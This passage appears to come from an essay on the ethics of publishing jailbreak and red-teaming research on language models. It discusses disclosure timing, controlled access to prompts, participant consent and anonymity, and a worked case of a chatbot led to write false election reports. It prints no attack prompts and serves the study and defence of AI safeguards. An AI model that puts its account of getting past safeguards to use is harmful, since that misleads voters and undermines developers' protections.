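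Publishing the benchmark's prompts would also mean that developers could train their models on them and improve their scores without making the models safer in general. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to most attack studies.

Under controlled access, whoever decides who sees the attacks may keep critics out. Maple and colleagues say that authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence, but the only outside check they describe so far is a review by one of MLCommons' own member organisations. A university team could avoid this problem by asking a committee with no stake in the results to decide who gets access. The committee should publish its criteria and the number of requests it refuses.

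### Missing code and busy defenders

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models. They found no usable code for 36 per cent of the papers, because the researchers had shared none, the link was broken or the folder was empty. None of the papers included a statement that its researchers had coordinated disclosure with a developer, and about half had no discussion of ethics.

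They believe that leaving out the code hurts defenders more than attackers. A criminal will make time to rebuild an attack from a written description, while defenders are already busy with alerts and repairs. They therefore recommend releasing working code when appropriate and otherwise explaining why it was withheld. They also ask researchers to consider whether to publish an attack at all if its code seems too dangerous to release.

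The argument is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The survey counted papers with missing code and did not compare how quickly defenders responded to attacks with and without code. Researchers may also have warned a developer without mentioning it in their paper. Many of the papers concerned older models and attacks such as tampering with training data, which take substantial programming to reproduce.

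Anyone can reuse a jailbreak written by a lay participant without rebuilding it, because the prompt is the whole attack. Releasing it saves a criminal as much effort as it saves a defender. The developer can get the prompt privately, so secrecy most harms defenders outside the developer, such as a small company that has built a service on somebody else's model. Controlled access would help these defenders if they knew whom to ask for the prompt.

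Researchers can also publish things that mainly help defence. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and releasing those rather than the attack. A jailbreak team could release a filter trained on its participants' prompts, or the software it used to run and score the sessions. An attacker can still study a filter to find out what it misses. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, released the attacks but not the program they used to score how harmless the answers were.

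### When the attack is already public

Researchers often defend publishing an attack by saying that it is already public. Ackles and Whitson (2026) rely partly on this argument in *Blind Compliance*, which reprints much of a jailbreak that was still in circulation to support a line-by-line reading of how the jailbreak treats the model. They reason that such texts are freely available among hobbyists but little studied elsewhere, so the paper is more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attack. They name the jailbreak's creator because he publicly takes credit for it.

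A jailbreak that is already public may still be unknown to many people who could misuse it. The forum where its creator promotes it has about 37,000 visitors a week, a tiny share of the people who use chatbots. A paper may reach others, and it will stay online after the forum post disappears. Still, someone looking for a jailbreak is more likely to search a forum than the academic literature, so the added risk in this case is probably small.

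Research can also add to a text that is already public. Ackles and Whitson considered whether their explanation of the jailbreak might make similar attacks more common or more effective. They removed some malicious examples from the reprint, which spares readers some unpleasant material but does little to prevent misuse, because they also told readers where to find the full version.

Their stronger defence is that they needed to publish the text, because nobody can check a close reading without seeing the passages it discusses. A team that reports only how many participants succeeded can't make that argument, because readers can understand a success rate without seeing the prompts.

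Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject two versions of the "already public" defence: that another group will soon publish the same research, and that a paper adds only a little to what others have published. If 50 teams each release a few prompts because each release seems trivial, the result is a large public library of attacks that no team chose to create.

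But their framework does take into account knowledge that attackers already share. A jailbreak that hobbyists are passing around is therefore less dangerous to reprint than one that has appeared only in a specialist paper.

Jailbreaks that are already public can also become more useful when researchers collect them. Yu and colleagues sorted public jailbreaks, tested them on commercial models and released human ratings of the answers. The ratings make it easier for a forum visitor to tell which jailbreaks work. They also help developers decide what to fix first, which is a good reason to give developers the ratings before anyone else.

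Researchers should also tell the developer about an attack, even if it is already public. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any company because the successful approaches belonged to a class of weakness already described in the literature. That is a reasonable argument against delaying publication, but a developer that knows about a type of attack may not know that its newest model is vulnerable to a particular prompt. Three of the four successful conversations worked on the first attempt, and Owiredu-Ashley could have sent the prompts in one email to each company.

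### What participants are owed

Participants wrote the attacks, so they have a claim to a say in how the attacks are used. Agreeing to let researchers analyse a session is different from agreeing to let them publish it. Ganguli and colleagues told their attackers that they might release transcripts without names, and warned them not to include personal details about themselves. Yu and colleagues quoted several participants' successful prompts in the paper and put some full conversations on the project's website. They don't report asking separately for permission to publish, although the consent form may have covered it.

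A release can also include more than researchers told people it would. Anthropic told the workers who reviewed transcripts that it might release aggregate statistics, but the public dataset includes their topic labels for 1,000 individual transcripts. The harm is slight because the labels reveal almost nothing about the reviewers. Still, a team should check its instructions against the final files before release.

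Removing names doesn't always make participants anonymous. In Anthropic's dataset, all attacks by the same worker carry the same number. The 50 or so most active workers averaged more than 600 attacks each. Someone who read all the text under one number could learn a lot about the worker's interests, spelling and sense of humour. Ganguli and colleagues state that nobody can identify an individual from the data, which is probably true for most workers. But their filter searched for patterns such as phone numbers and addresses, so it could miss other identifying details, such as a worker's mention of an unusual job in a small town.

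Giving every transcript its own number would protect people better, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking whether a few prolific workers had distorted the results, which is a real concern with this dataset. A compromise is to publish the transcripts unlinked and let approved researchers see which ones came from the same worker.

Anonymity makes it harder to give credit. Software companies often thank people by name for reporting a flaw, and Lent and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as highly prestigious for researchers. The paper on the fake news experiment doesn't name the novices who found a new kind of attack. A lay participant might be proud to be named for such a discovery, but might also be horrified if their name appeared next to a racist joke.

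The team should ask participants about credit after the session, when they know what they produced, and let them choose a pseudonym. It can thank people in the acknowledgements without saying who wrote which prompt. If the attacks stay secret, participants may struggle to prove later that they found an attack first. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions, which keep a private record of who submitted what and when.

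Participants also have an interest in whether the results are published. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, but the government withheld the results for political reasons.

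The Decoder describes the exercise as part of a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, with the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence. When NIST launched the programme, it promised in *AI Evaluations* (2024) to engage the public and advance the science of measuring AI risks. Some of the results came out a year after the exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the exercise's design and findings but doesn't identify the government partner, and treats NIST's own pilot as a separate event held online.

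Unlike the professionals at CAMLIS, lay participants usually can't find other outlets for their work. A review board lets a team expose them to risk partly for the knowledge the study will produce, so an unpublished study loses much of its justification. It may still do some good if the developer privately fixes the problems participants found, but the participants should hear about those fixes too.

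This gives participants a claim to have the finding published, though not the prompts. The researchers should agree in advance with any funder or developer that it can delay publication of the finding for a fixed period but can't suppress it. If they can't get that agreement, they should state in the consent form who can block publication. They should also send every participant a short summary of what the study found and whether anyone acted on it.

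### One finding, five choices

Suppose a university team recruits 80 adults to try to make a commercial chatbot write a false report that polling stations in an invented town have closed. The developer has agreed to the test. Twelve participants succeed, most by exploiting the same weakness, and three of their prompts work almost every time the team repeats them.

The team should immediately send the developer the three prompts, the dates, the model version and a publication date 90 days away. After that, the study's five products need different treatment.

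The team can publish the finding on day 90 whatever the developer does. Twelve out of 80 participants is 15 per cent, but with so few people, the true rate for similar participants could plausibly be from 9 to 24 per cent. The team should publish that range with the 15 per cent figure, because newspapers may repeat the figure.

Whether to describe the class of weakness is harder to decide. Suppose the developer blocks the three prompts within two weeks but says that the underlying weakness will take a year to remove. The team should normally still publish a general description on day 90, so that other developers can test their own chatbots. If a real election is due on day 100, however, it would make sense to wait until the polls close. Other developers would get the description less than two weeks later, and false reports about polling stations do most of their harm before an election.

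The team should withhold the exact prompts. Most participants failed, so a working prompt would help many people who couldn't write one themselves. Approved researchers could apply to see the prompts, and the team could reconsider after the developer retires the model. Even then, it should first check that the prompts don't work on the model's replacement.

Readers can understand the result without seeing the harmful outputs, so the paper can describe one of them in a sentence. The team should store the outputs securely for as long as reviewers may need to check the scoring, then delete them. The invented town limits the damage if a copy leaks, but somebody could still replace its name with a real one.

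The team should not publish the transcripts of successful attacks, because they contain the prompts that worked. It could release transcripts of failed attempts with the participants' consent, after a member of the team has read each one to check for personal details. These transcripts would show how ordinary people respond to a refusal, which may be the most useful data in the study. But Yu and colleagues used software to turn most of their participants' failed attempts into successful ones, so the team should first try something similar on its own transcripts and hold back any that are easy to convert.

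If the developer had never replied, the team could still publish the finding and a general description on day 90, and warn election officials beforehand. If the model were open-weight, nobody could block the prompts everywhere, but advance notice would give companies that use the model time to add their own filters. If the participants had been seeking instructions for a biological weapon, the team should give the details only to the developer and the responsible government agency. It might publish only that the safeguard had failed, and should leave out the model's name until the developer had fixed the safeguard.
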